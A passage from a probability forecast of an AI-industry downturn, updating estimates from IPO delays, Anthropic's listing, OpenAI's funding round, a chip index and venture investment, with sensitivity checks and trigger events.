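| Ratio for Anthropic's listing | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All ratios multiplied | 2.14 | 1.42 |
| Updated probability | 27% | 20% |

The lower figure is probably closer, because the 20% rate in the first column leaves out companies that postponed and later listed.

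Anthropic's listing lowers the estimates substantially, since the delays alone would give 43% with the first class and 27% with the second. But the calculation assumes that Anthropic was as likely to delay as other companies in its class. If it was strong enough to list in almost any market, its listing is weaker evidence against a turn. A ratio of 0.9 for the listing would give 40% and 25%.

The reason for OpenAI's delay matters much less. If OpenAI delayed purely for safety reasons, removing it changes the results to 25% and 18%. Adding DayOne raises them to 30% and 22%. Both changes are small because each extra delay adds little once the others are known.

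The biggest source of uncertainty is the starting probability, which could reasonably have been anywhere from 10% to 25% in early autumn. Starting at 10% with the second class gives 14%, and starting at 25% with the first gives 42%. Two forecasters could study every postponed listing in detail and still disagree, mainly about how often booms end badly.

### The forecast on December 5

A forecast for the twelve months from December 5 should start with share prices, because they have changed far more than the listings. As of December 4, the chip index needed to fall only about another 6% by a month-end to meet the share-price condition for a turn.

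If the index has no trend and its monthly moves have a standard deviation of 10%, it has roughly a 70% chance of ending at least one of the next twelve months low enough. That standard deviation is modest for an index that lost 20.6% in July.

A turn also requires a large fall in venture investment or in the number of IPOs. The earlier estimate assumed that one of these would follow half to two-thirds of crashes. That is too high here, because the index could meet its condition by falling only a little further, and a shallow fall is less likely to affect venture investment or IPOs. If the fraction is between a third and a half, the probability of a turn is 23% to 35%, or about 30%.

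The listing news should barely change the 30% figure. The September delays may have foreshadowed the fall in chip shares, but the figure already accounts for that fall. OpenAI's unfinished round is a reason to raise it slightly, and Anthropic's IPO is a reason to lower it slightly.

This estimate ignores changes in venture investment that come only from mega-rounds. The combined test as written counts them, which makes it easier to meet. Its venture condition will hold by the middle of 2027 unless AI companies raise more than about $80 billion a quarter. The money from Anthropic's IPO won't count as venture investment, and neither will any it raises later by selling listed shares. If the chance of meeting the venture condition this way is 60% to 70%, the probability of meeting the test as written is about 42% to 49%. Anyone recording a forecast should state which version it uses.

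Several events could change the 30% estimate within months:

- If the chip index ends December below about 8,780, the share-price condition will hold, and the probability should rise to about 40%.
- If the index is back above 11,000 at the end of March, the probability for the remaining nine months should fall to about 15%.
- If OpenAI completes its round at $1.25 trillion with an investor that sells it nothing setting the price, the probability should fall by a few points. A price below that of its previous round, which was less than a year ago, should raise it by more.
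- If SB Energy lists or delays again, the probability should change by only a point or two.
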